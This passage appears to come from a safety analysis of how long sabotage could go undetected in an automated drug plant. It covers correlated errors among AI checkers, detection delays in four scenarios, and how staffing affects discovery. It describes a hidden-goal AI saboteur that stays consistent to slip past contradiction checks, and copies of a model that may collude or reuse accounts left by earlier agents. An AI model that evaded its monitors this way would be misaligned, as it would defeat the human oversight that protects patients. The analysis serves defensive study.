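| 0% | Fully independent checks | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2% | Pairs of components in US nuclear plants | 7 months | 10 months |
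| 20% | Highest value for oil and gas equipment | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 30% | Worst score in the rating scheme | 13 months | 3.4 years |
| 100% | One AI system with one blind spot | 2.5 years | 10 years |

When harm is slow and the beta factor is 20%, the one case in five where all three checks fail accounts for four fifths of the mean delay. A plant that wants to shorten the mean delay should therefore put most of its effort into preventing shared failures, even if this makes each check slightly less sensitive.

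### Why more AI checks may add little

AI checkers seem to fail together far more often than pumps do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose two AI inspectors each miss 10% of bad batches. If their errors were independent, only 1% of bad batches would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, 4.2% would get past both. The second inspector would miss 42% of the bad batches that the first missed.

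Buying the second inspector from another company may not help much. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, which would still leave 3.3% of bad batches undetected. In the experiments, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Mixing families lowered the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

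Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The same measure gave between four and six for human annotators. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

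Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The gap is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems, but it suggests that a plant can't safely rely on testing checks two at a time to estimate how often three would fail together.

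*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three AI models also made similar errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. Some of the models in these studies are now old, but newer ones may not err more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

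In these studies, every model answered the same written questions. Two checks in a factory could use different sensors, which should make their errors less alike, so a separate instrument probably helps more than a separate model reading the same data. The studies also measured unintentional mistakes. Copies of a model that was hiding something might be even worse at checking each other, since agents in the AISI incident used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

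In the model, adding a fourth in-house check with a rate of 2 per year would cut the mean delay from 3 months to 2 if the check worked independently. If the same AI system ran all four checks and they failed together, the delay would stay at 2.5 years, even though the plant would have another clean result to show an auditor.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. An auditor gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, for example that a batch is above the strength limit and that it is below. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But this method finds only contradictions, and a competent saboteur would be consistent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) is named for the general condition in which a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. Taking more of the same measurements would not reveal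 such a failure.

### Four scenarios

The ranges below are rough judgements about a plant where one AI system runs the in-house tests, the process monitoring and the record review.

| Scenario | If those checks work | If they all fail | Basis for the last range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute poisoning | Before sale, if a test covers the poison | 5 weeks to 18 months | Coldrif, The Gambia, heparin, gentamicin |
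| 10% loss of strength | Before sale | 4 to 30 years | Ranbaxy, Courtney, Sapa, Bradken |
| Slow carcinogen | Before sale, if a test covers it | 6 to 36 years | Valsartan, ranitidine |
| One contaminated vial in 10,000 | About 2.5 years | Months to over 20 years | Sampling and reporting calculations |

If a poison makes people ill within days, the loss of the in-house checks matters less, because doctors will probably raise the alarm soon anyway. The two syrup cases suggest a rate of roughly 5 to 10 a year for reports of harm, far above the invented rate of 0.3. The estimate's weakest assumption is that the dose is high from the start. A saboteur could keep it too low to cause recognisable reactions, as the early doses in the contaminated heparin may have been.

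Patients are much less likely to expose a loss of strength, so discovery depends on outsiders or staff. An outside laboratory would easily measure a 10% loss if it tested the product, but at the FDA's recent pace of surveillance testing, an approved medicine would be tested fewer than 0.003 times a year on average. If a separate laboratory retests the medicine on import into the European Union, it would probably catch the loss in the first batch. For other medicines, the range assumes that an automated plant would offer as many chances for accidental discovery as Sapa or Bradken did, which is doubtful if few people work there.

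The range for a slow carcinogen comes from only two drugs, neither of which was sabotaged. Its weakest point is the assumption that somebody will eventually run a suitable test. Neither discovery was bound to happen, so detection could take longer than 36 years.

No case in the table resembles the rare contaminated vial, possibly because such faults seldom come to light. If the plant sells 2.4 million vials a year and everyone who receives a contaminated one falls ill, there would be 20 patients a month. If doctors report only one illness in 20, as in the earlier example of under-reporting, the EudraVigilance algorithm would take about 23 years on average to raise an alert. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that the illnesses are scattered and look ordinary. A cluster of infections with a rare bacterium, like the one that exposed the contaminated urokinase in Italy, could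 reveal the fault within months.

### How AI could change the delays

AI could shorten many of these delays if people outside the plant used it. Laboratories could screen more samples and interpret unusual chemical fingerprints faster, and regulators could read every free-text complaint. Suppose this doubled the invented rate for reports of harm to 0.6 and raised the rate for outside testing to 0.5. With all the in-house checks disabled, the mean delay would fall from 2.5 years to 11 months, or from 10 years to 2 if the harm was slow to appear. In the slow case, the improvement would come entirely from the extra testing, because there would be no reports of harm to analyze.

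Automation inside the plant could have the opposite effect by removing people who might notice a fault or speak up. Suppose each worker has a 2% chance per year of spotting the sabotage and getting someone to act. Twenty workers then add 0.4 per year to the detection rate, while two add 0.04. With slow harm and no working in-house checks, the mean delay is 2 years with twenty workers and about 7 with two. The 2% is invented and may be too high, since few of Sapa's technicians are known to have complained.

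The two metal companies responded to their frauds differently. Sapa automated its strength tests and audited all its US testing laboratories, according to the Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Bradken installed a laboratory information system with anti-fraud controls and created new jobs overseeing testing, the Department of Justice reported in 2020. Bradken's approach seems safer for a plant adopting AI because it adds people who can watch the software.

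Outside checks could also become less independent as AI spreads. If the plant, its customers and the official laboratory all used the same AI model to interpret results, one blind spot could affect all of them. The invented rate of 0.1 for outside testing might then fall almost to zero, and the calculation would no longer give a useful limit on how long sabotage could go undetected. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping some tests that a chemist can carry out and interpret without the AI model.
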